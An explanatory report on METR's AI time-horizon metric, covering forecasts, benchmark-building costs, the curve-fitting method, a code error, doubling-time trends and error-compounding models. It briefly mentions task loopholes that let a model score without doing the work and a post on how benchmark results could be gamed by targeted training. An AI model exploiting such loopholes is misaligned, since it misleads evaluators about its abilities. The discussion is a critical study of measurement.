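The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The biggest miss was on Cybench, where some forecasters had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores because evidence of hacking ability would attract scrutiny. These forecasters were predicting what companies would publish as well as what their models could do.

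The group was not typical of AI researchers. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who did tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the rest, but were about as accurate. The group forecast benchmark scores well but badly underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the result was $30.4 billion.

The survey's new round, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, invited predictions on topics including benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. Its questions close at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also asked its panel about METR's time horizon.

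### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, despite overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark. In January 2026 she published new forecasts in Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

The longest horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the figure because recent progress looked faster. In an informal poll in late 2025, about a dozen METR staff had given similar odds, averaging 68 percent for more than 16 hours and 29 percent for more than 32.

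In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked far too cautious. She pointed to Claude Opus 4.6, which had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours only two and a half months after its predecessor's release. The estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were hard enough to test the model's limits. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once each. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

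She had also predicted that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, and developers have released stronger models since. Traders on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* at one point considered 170 to 175 the most likely range. The index is therefore much weaker evidence than the time horizon that her January forecasts were too low.

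Her January post also listed ten concrete tasks, five that she thought AI would probably manage by December and five that it probably would not. When she reviewed them in August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), models had finished a Pokémon game and earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They had also proved enough new theorems that she considered one of the harder tasks, producing a publishable mathematics paper, achieved in spirit. But she saw no sign that AI could organise a 100-guest wedding, which involves weeks of dealing with suppliers. She judged that such milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected, but noted that she had picked tasks easy to specify, which tends to favour AI.

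In November Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That figure is close to Cotra's January median and far below her March guess, but it comes from a different set of tasks. According to Newsroom America, the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended work than the old one. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, the old suite would have given a higher figure.

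The human times behind the estimate add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between individual people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For an estimate of 27 hours, the range would be about 12 to 62 hours. Cotra's January median and her 80th percentile of 40 hours both lie well inside that range, so the November result can't be used to tell which was closer to the truth.

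## Why most benchmark tasks are short

METR could narrow that range by adding long tasks and timing more people on them. Both are expensive, because almost every step in making a benchmark task costs more when the task is longer.

### Writing a task and building its environment

Most of the longer tasks in METR's suite come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 97 of them, along with the seven machine-learning problems in RE-Bench and 66 single-step tasks called SWAA, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password.

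An HCAST task consists of short written instructions, starting materials such as code and data, and a program that scores the result. One of the shortest is to look up a fact on Wikipedia, which takes a person about a minute. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a script that does the conversion. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster without changing what it does.

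Task writers have to anticipate every acceptable result so that the scoring program accepts all of them and rejects everything else. This is harder for larger jobs, which involve more decisions that competent people could make differently. OpenAI's audits found that benchmark makers often got this wrong even for small bug fixes.

SWE-bench reuses bug reports, fixes and tests from open-source projects, so most of its material did not have to be written from scratch. In a sample from SWE-bench Verified that METR (2026) examined, the fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with over 500 in one of METR's earlier studies. METR (2025) pointed out that tests like SWE-bench's also make marking easy, since they run quickly and evaluators can reuse them for every new model.

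Each task also needs an environment, a copy of the code and supporting software where an agent can work without affecting anything else. Epoch AI fitted the environments for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks into 30 gigabytes and ran the whole benchmark in 62 minutes on a single cloud machine. A month of ordinary office work would be much harder to package because the environment would need colleagues who answer questions, documents that other people keep editing, and data that arrives during the work.

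### Paying people to attempt it

Human baselines are where length costs the most. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and three people attempt each one at $100 an hour:

| Task length | Hours of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 75 | $7,500 |
| 1 hour | 300 | $30,000 |
| 8 hours | 2,400 | $240,000 |
| 1 working week (40 hours) | 12,000 | $1.2 million |
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 50,100 | $5 million |

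These figures assume that every attempt succeeds. In Kwa and colleagues' data, only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and the success rate on the longer tasks was often below half. If half of all attempts take the full time and then fail, three successes take six attempts on average, and the month-long benchmark costs $10 million.

Some people give up early, which saves money but makes the results harder to interpret. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors, as they do for models, and got only about an hour and a half. They consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or moving on to a task they were more likely to finish.

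Supervision adds to the cost. METR records contractors' screens and audio so that reviewers can check for cheating, and a month-long attempt would produce 167 hours of recordings. The more than 800 human attempts behind the 2025 paper took 2,529 hours in total. That time would cover only 15 attempts at month-long tasks, or three attempts at each of five tasks.

According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Finding the people may be harder than paying them. Lee doubted METR could recruit enough experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs.

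### Checking the task and running models on it

A model's failure on a task is informative only if the task can be solved. Kwa and colleagues therefore made sure a person had completed each of their tasks at least once, and METR's own staff did many of these checks. For SWE-bench, the project's original fix shows that a solution exists. For a new month-long task, this check alone would take about a month of skilled work.

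Task suites can still contain faults. When METR revised its suite for *Time Horizon 1.1*, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because of confusing instructions, errors in the scoring program, or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. If a correction makes an earlier human attempt unusable, repeating it at $100 an hour costs $25 for a 15-minute task and $16,700 for a month-long one.

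Running models on short tasks is cheap by comparison. An evaluation on METR's suite involves about 1,000 runs, which METR says should take about a day, though breakdowns and repairs usually make it longer. Very long tasks can cost far more. Adamczewski of Epoch AI put the cost of a test like Anthropic's experiment, in which AI wrote a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run), in the tens of thousands of dollars for a single output. At $20,000 a run, METR's usual six runs would cost $120,000 for one task and one model.

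### Task lengths in well-known tests

The lengths of existing tasks reflect these costs. OpenAI published its annotators' time estimates with SWE-bench Verified, and Brand and Denain counted only three tasks in the longest time category.

| Test | Tasks | Task lengths | Where the times come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Measured, with METR staff |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 196 under 15 minutes, 259 from 15 minutes to 1 hour, 42 from 1 to 4 hours, 3 over 4 hours | Annotators' estimates |
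| HCAST, as used in 2025 | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Mostly measured, with estimates for 21 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | A fixed time limit |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 228 | 31 of 8 hours or more, up from 14 in the first version | Of those 31, 5 measured and 26 estimated |

RE-Bench allotted contractors eight hours, and they used the full time to get the best score they could. METR counts a model as successful if it matches the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours. The contractors could use AI tools, which may have raised that average.

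The SWE-bench Verified time estimates are for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that their contractors, who lacked that preparation, took longer than the estimates, especially on the easiest tasks. Similarly, on real problems from METR's own code, contractors took five to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer five minutes, which would place it among SWE-bench Verified's shortest tasks, and a contractor 81 minutes, which would place it among the longest 9 percent.

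For many other benchmarks, nobody has timed people systematically. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine of them using partly improvised figures. For a mathematics contest with 15 questions and a three-hour limit, Thomas Kwa estimated how test-takers should divide their time and assumed that the longest question took five times as long as the shortest. For the MATH benchmark, Kwa attempted a sample of questions.

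Errors in task times matter most for long tasks because there are so few long tasks. METR more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more, but the number of those with measured times fell from six to five. Its estimates for the rest draw on informal trial runs and on similar tasks that people have completed. The times for the longest tasks therefore depend mainly on staff judgement.

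### Selection towards tidy tasks

Benchmark tasks are cheapest to build when their makers can specify them fully in writing, they don't involve other people, and a program can mark the result. Many short jobs meet all three conditions, but few jobs that last for months do. For example, the repair to the online shop's tax calculation would make a good benchmark task. The attempt to rescue a failing research project would make a poor one because nobody can specify it in advance, it depends on colleagues, and a program can't judge the outcome.

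The long tasks that do get built are therefore unusual examples of long work. MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming tasks from Epoch AI and METR, consists of rewriting existing programs from scratch. This is one of the few jobs that can last for weeks and still be easy to specify and grade. The original program defines exactly what the new one has to do, and a computer can compare their outputs.

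The tasks that Kwa and colleagues used are self-contained and scored by a program, and they are easier to manage than real work in other ways too. Few require careful use of a limited resource, the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. METR chose forgiving tasks partly to save money on human baselines. If one slip in the sixth hour could ruin an eight-hour task, METR would often pay for most of a day's work without getting a usable completion time.

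To see whether this tidiness affects the results, Kwa and colleagues rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length, but scores improved at a similar pace on both. This is some evidence that tidy tasks can show how fast models are improving, even if they exaggerate what models can do. But a program graded even the messiest tasks, so the comparison can't show how fast models are improving at work that needs human judgement to grade.

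Selection also affects which occupations benchmarks cover. In its comparison across subjects, METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills mostly absent from the benchmarks it examined. METR also expects benchmark tasks to be easier for AI than real work in the same field, because developers can more easily train models on tasks that are cheap to run and score. It does not know how large the gap is, or whether AI is also improving more slowly at real work.

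### Many short tasks or a few long ones

A fixed budget buys far fewer long tasks than short ones, so a benchmark of long tasks gives less precise scores. The table below shows how many tasks $250,000 would buy with three human attempts per task at $100 an hour, leaving out all other costs. The last column gives the textbook standard error for a model that solves half the tasks.

| Task length | Number of tasks | Standard error |
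|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3,333 | 0.9 points |
| 1 hour | 833 | 1.7 points |
| 8 hours | 104 | 4.9 points |
| 1 working week | 21 | 11 points |
| 1 working month | 5 | 22 points |

On a five-task benchmark, a model that solves four tasks may be no better than one that solves two. The 15-minute tasks would rank this year's models much more clearly, even if the month-long ones measure something closer to what people want to know.

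Running each model more times on the same tasks reduces uncertainty only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Repeated runs therefore gave new information about only the remaining third.

METR's results show how much a few extra long tasks can reduce uncertainty. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times the estimate with the original suite, and 2.3 times with the additional long tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*. But the uncertainty grew again with Claude Opus 4.6. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20 hours.

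### Whether AI can make long tasks cheaper

AI agents can now do some of the work of building benchmarks, and Adamczewski and Burnham of Epoch AI expect benchmark makers to keep up. Adamczewski's best guess was that AI had doubled his speed, though he called this very uncertain. He also thought that work on MirrorCode would have gone considerably faster with three engineers instead of one, since people can add tasks to a benchmark in parallel.

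The savings are mostly in programming, however. Burnham said the main obstacle for FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems, was thinking of suitable problems, and that AI was not very good at this. METR's staff were also unimpressed by AI-designed evaluations, Newsroom America reported. Faster programming also doesn't shorten the human attempts. If an engineer takes a week to build a month-long task, at a cost of $4,000, and three human attempts cost another $50,100, doubling the engineer's speed reduces the total cost by less than 4 percent.

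Benchmark makers can save far more by not timing people at all. METR did this for most of its longest tasks, and the human times for MirrorCode are guesses. Such a test can still show whether a model finishes a task, but it is a much less reliable measure of how long the task would take a person.

Adamczewski also argues that better measurements become more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, so funders should be willing to pay more for them. Burnham suggested comparing benchmark budgets with AI companies' revenue. By that standard, $5 million for a month-long benchmark is small. Cost is a serious obstacle for a nonprofit or university group, but it doesn't explain why the largest developers have not published such a benchmark.

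A month-long attempt also takes a month, regardless of budget. If one person first checks that the task is solvable and others then attempt it, two months pass before METR has a human time to compare with a model's result. Among models released since 2024, the time horizon on METR's revised suite doubled about every 89 days. At that pace, it would grow by about 60 percent in those two months. Burnham recommends giving an agent a sample task before building the rest of a benchmark, and changing the plan if the agent solves it. That would at least avoid paying people to spend a month on something models can already do.

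## How a time horizon is calculated and where it stops working

METR's time horizon combines how long tasks take people with how often a model succeeds at them. Kwa and colleagues set out the calculation in 2025. METR has since changed the tasks and corrected one error, but the basic method is the same.

### Fitting a curve to passes and failures

The human times come from paid attempts or, for most of the longest tasks, from staff estimates. For the 2025 paper, each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs, METR set a pass mark that represented human performance.

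Models usually succeed less often at longer tasks. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task length, p is the model's probability of success at that length, and h is its 50 percent time horizon. The slope, b, sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times the task length would have to double to reach the horizon. When t equals h, the difference is zero and p is 50 percent.

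METR's formula is the item response formula with one change. Researchers who use item response theory normally infer a question's difficulty from how test-takers do on it. METR instead sets a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it, so a model's ability can be expressed in minutes or hours.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a slope b of 0.6. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's probability of success is p = 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23 percent. For 80 percent success, b times the number of doublings below the horizon must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. The task must therefore be about 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, which is about 48 minutes.

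| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

For each model, METR finds the values of h and b that make the actual passes and failures most probable. Some tasks belong to families of variants, so METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the size of its family, to keep large families from dominating. Sixteen variants of one task together count as much as four unrelated tasks.

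To get a confidence interval, METR draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to this sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons form the interval.

### What a four-hour horizon means

A model with a four-hour horizon can still be too unreliable to replace a person for four hours. The model in the example fails 23 percent of one-hour tasks. Someone who gave it eight such tasks should expect about two failures, and would have to check all eight to find them. Thomas Kwa, in METR's note on limitations, points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, because reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot. The formula puts the example model's 98 percent horizon at less than three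 minutes.

METR can't check the curve that far up. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the whole *Time Horizon 1.1* suite contains. It would also require that far fewer than 1 percent of those tasks be faulty. If 2 percent were impossible, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero.

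METR publishes 80 percent horizons, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones. It calculates both from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. If a model starts to pass some very long tasks and otherwise stays the same, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the 80 percent horizon can fall.

The time a model saves people also doesn't grow in proportion to its horizon. A model with twice the horizon might need help half as often, but Kwa expects the remaining failures to be more complex and take longer to fix. To calculate the time saved, researchers would need records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the job themselves.

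A task's length may be a poor guide to its difficulty on other sets of tasks. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with their real prices, which should roughly reflect the hours each job takes. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and Kwa doesn't know why. Horizons can also be much shorter outside software. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when METR's estimate for software was about two hours.

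### The doubling time

METR plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth forms a straight line. In March 2025, it first estimated the doubling time at about seven months. A later version of the paper added OpenAI's o3. The horizons in that version range from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, which is 11.7 doublings in a little over six years. From the best-fitting line, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. According to METR, linear growth fitted much worse, and so did a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

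The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, which raises the trend line without making it steeper. Even if all the horizons were ten times too long, models would reach any given horizon only 3.3 doublings later than projected, or just under two years at the 2025 rate.

Later estimates were shorter, partly because they covered more recent models and partly because the tasks had changed.

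| Published | Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (later version of the paper) | 170 | Since 2019 | 207 days (6.8 months) | 3.4 times |
| January 2026 | 170 | Since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 4.6 times |
| January 2026 | 228 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | 228 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |

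The two middle rows show the effect of changing the tasks. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR removed faulty tasks, added 73 from HCAST that had since passed its quality checks, and revised the human times for 26 others. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 percent. The trend line became steeper because the earlier models' horizons fell and the later models' rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It also switched to different testing software, but this had little effect.

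Newsroom America reported that METR updated the plot in November 2026 and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But the new suite's doubling time is hard to compare with January's because the new tasks are longer and more open-ended, so any difference could come from the tasks instead of the models.

There is better evidence that horizons have grown faster in recent years than before. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kwa and colleagues got only about 70 days when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. However, annotators probably underestimated how long the benchmark's easiest tasks take, which would make early models' horizons too short and the growth look too fast.

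Using human time to measure difficulty could also account for part of the speed-up. Fithian points out that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, released in early 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the revised suite, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two years later, had a horizon of one hour, so models passed through this easier range between those releases. But the easier range can't explain the next nine months, when the best horizon rose from one hour to more than five, doubling every 3.7 months.

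### Where the tasks run out

METR can measure a model's time horizon well only if its suite has plenty of shorter tasks that the model usually passes and plenty of longer ones that it usually fails. By February 2026, METR had too few tasks that the best models failed. None of its tasks took more than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of those over eight hours at least some of the time. It passed four of them reliably, according to Cotra.

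METR first estimated the model's horizon at 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval that reached 98 hours. After correcting an error in the calculation, it lowered the estimate to 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The upper limits lie far beyond the longest task because METR calculates them from random samples of the tasks, and some samples leave out most of the long tasks that the model failed. With so few failures, the fitted curve falls very slowly and doesn't cross 50 percent until well past 30 hours.

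An interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or 11 months of progress at the fastest of January's rates and 16 months at the 131-day rate. The lower limit is about the same as METR's January estimate for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. All the models attempt the same tasks, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. Still, Kwa writes that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best.

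In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### The regularisation error

When few tasks lie beyond the horizon, the estimate depends heavily on the slope, which the program has to infer mostly from shorter tasks. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's code made every slope too shallow. METR explained the mistake in a note on its modelling choices. The program should have maximised L, the log-likelihood, which measures how well the curve fits the results. It actually maximised

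10L − b²

The second term is a form of regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values. In this case it pulled the slope towards zero.

Suppose that a model passes 80 percent of two-hour tasks, and that the suite has few longer ones. A curve with a slope of 0.6 then reaches 50 percent at 9.9 hours, while one with a slope of 0.5 reaches it at 13.7 hours. For weak models, a flatter curve through the same results crosses 50 percent at a shorter length instead, because most tasks lie beyond these models' horizons.

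The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less, so the error had exaggerated both the latest figures and the growth in horizons. But a 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, which matters little for a trend that covers more than 11 doublings.

### Other modelling choices

Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. A steep logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost certainly pass a task that takes a few seconds, yet strong models occasionally fail such tasks. A failure where the predicted success rate is 99.9 percent lowers the log-likelihood L by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure where the predicted rate is 50 percent. The best fit is then a flatter curve, which makes these failures more probable but also moves the 50 percent point to longer tasks.

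To show the effect, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

METR then tried other kinds of curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. A logistic curve with one slope for all models was the best of the curves at predicting results on task families that METR had left out of the fit. It would put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes.

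Errors in the human times add to the problem. METR estimated that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of staff estimates within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are therefore likely to be too high, and a model that passes those tasks gets too much credit. As a simple check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15 percent.

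METR also tried a more elaborate correction, in which it added extra random errors to the task lengths, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no errors. This lowered the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon by 36 percent. METR considers the result very uncertain and could not rule out reductions from zero to 60 percent for the leading models.

Another reasonable choice is to leave out the 15 percent of tasks that are public, in case models have seen them in training. For most models this changed the horizon by no more than 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent. The public tasks include all five RE-Bench problems still in the suite, and Opus 4.6 had done far better on those than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the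 estimate.

| Calculation | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First estimate, with the regularisation error | 14 h 30 min |
| Corrected estimate | 12 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

All six figures come from the same model's attempts at METR's tasks, and all lie within the corrected interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is barely inside it. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

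### How well the trend holds up

METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exactly known. In a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, ErnestScribbler accounted for the uncertainty in those times, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent. A systematic error in the times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

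An error that affects all tasks equally does not change the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had done METR's harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. If they had, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than METR reported. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on the revised suite rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. If times at the upper end were too short by a factor of two, the true rise would be 7.5 doublings, and the doubling time would be 13 percent shorter.

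Times that are too long at the upper end, which are likely according to METR's modelling note, would have the opposite effect. Tom Cunningham of METR has warned that a systematic error in either direction could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured times.

*How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, criticized the number and kinds of long tasks. It pointed out that in 2025 the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, so each task was worth about seven percentage points of a model's success rate in that range. Only six tasks took two to four hours, and most of those were capture-the-flag contests, security exercises in which competitors break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

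Claude 3.7 Sonnet never succeeded on any of those six. *How to game the METR plot* suggested that Anthropic might have been cautious about teaching it hacking skills, which criminals could misuse. If so, the model's horizon partly reflected a safety decision. A developer could also lengthen a model's horizon by training it on security contests, perhaps without meaning to affect METR's results.

A commenter replied that individual horizons are noisy and easy to game, but that the six-year trend and similar trends in other datasets are much harder to dismiss. When METR excluded the public tasks, most models' horizons hardly changed, which gives this reply some support. But training on security contests in general would also help with private security tasks, so METR's test can't rule out the problem.

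Kwa concedes part of the objection in a note on limitations. METR mostly builds tasks that current models fail but might pass within a year or two, which could bias the selection. By January 2026, the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was also becoming a problem. Kwa still stands by the long-run trend and considers it more important than any model's exact horizon. But to avoid overestimating what models can do in real work, METR would need tasks more realistic than the ones developers use for training, and Kwa considers these hard to build.

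## Why a long task is more than many short ones

METR's fitted curve shows how success falls as tasks get longer, but not why. The simplest explanation is that a long task offers more chances to go wrong.

### Compounding errors and repairs

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It finishes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or 37 percent. At 1,000 steps, its chance is about one in 23,000.

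Agents can also notice a mistake and fix it. If e is the error rate per step and r is the share of errors that the agent repairs, its chance of finishing n steps is

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

| Share of errors repaired (1% error rate) | Success at 100 steps | Success at 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% | 693 |
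| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Repairing nine out of ten errors helps exactly as much as making one-tenth as many, so error recovery matters as much as accuracy. The formula slightly overstates the benefit of repairs because it leaves out the effort they take and any damage that remains afterward.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop software, the agents fixed 725 of their 1,403 errors without help. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6 percent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9 percent. According to the formula, that difference alone would let the newer model run for 1.6 times as many steps at the same error rate.

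Agents that repaired all their errors completed 60.0 percent of tasks. Those that repaired only some completed 18.0 percent, no better than the 20.6 percent for those that repaired none. This fits the assumption that one unrepaired error can ruin a task. But easier tasks probably also produce errors that are easier to fix, so the repairs may not account for the whole difference.

Agents often fail to act on signs that something is wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the original fault in 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents. The median fault occurred 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out successful runs, so it can't show how often agents recover.

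One reason may be that models treat their own statements differently from statements from other sources. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models rarely pointed out a false claim in their own reasoning on mathematics problems, but often did so when the same words appeared to come from a user or a tool. Changing the claim's apparent source led models to point out more errors but didn't improve their final answers, because they often reached the right answer anyway without mentioning the mistake.

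### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's data, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its probability of success is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task length and h is the 50 percent time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with even odds of finishing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

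The model has only one adjustable number, so the 50 percent horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times as long, and the 99 percent horizon is about 1/69 as long. An agent with an eight-hour 50 percent horizon could complete tasks of 2 hours 35 minutes with 80 percent reliability, but only seven-minute tasks with 99 percent reliability.

METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for a 50 percent success rate and 15 minutes for 80 percent. Ord's model predicts 19 minutes at 80 percent, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord also drew the exponential curve over METR's results for six models and judged, without a formal comparison, that it fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curve. However, Ord's predictions miss mostly in one direction. METR's 50 percent horizons are four to six times as long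 as its 80 percent horizons, while a constant failure rate implies only three times.

People depart further from the constant-rate model. METR's contractors had a horizon of only about an hour and a half, yet they succeeded at more than 20 percent of the tasks that took 12 hours. The model predicts 0.4 percent (Ord mistakenly gives 6.25 percent). Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures might mix people of different ability.

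In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

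| Task length, compared with the 50% horizon | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical AI (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 times | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

In the Weibull model, a lower k means better results on very long tasks and worse results on short ones. With k at 0.6, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 25 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times longer, so Ord considers 99 percent horizons deeply uncertain.

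The falling failure rate in the Weibull fit could come from averaging over different tasks, rather than from agents becoming less likely to fail as they work. Suppose that each task has a constant failure rate, but half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 16 hours. Average success is 45 percent at four hours and 25 percent at 16. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 45 percent success at four hours would mean only 4 percent at 16. So the failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant in each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

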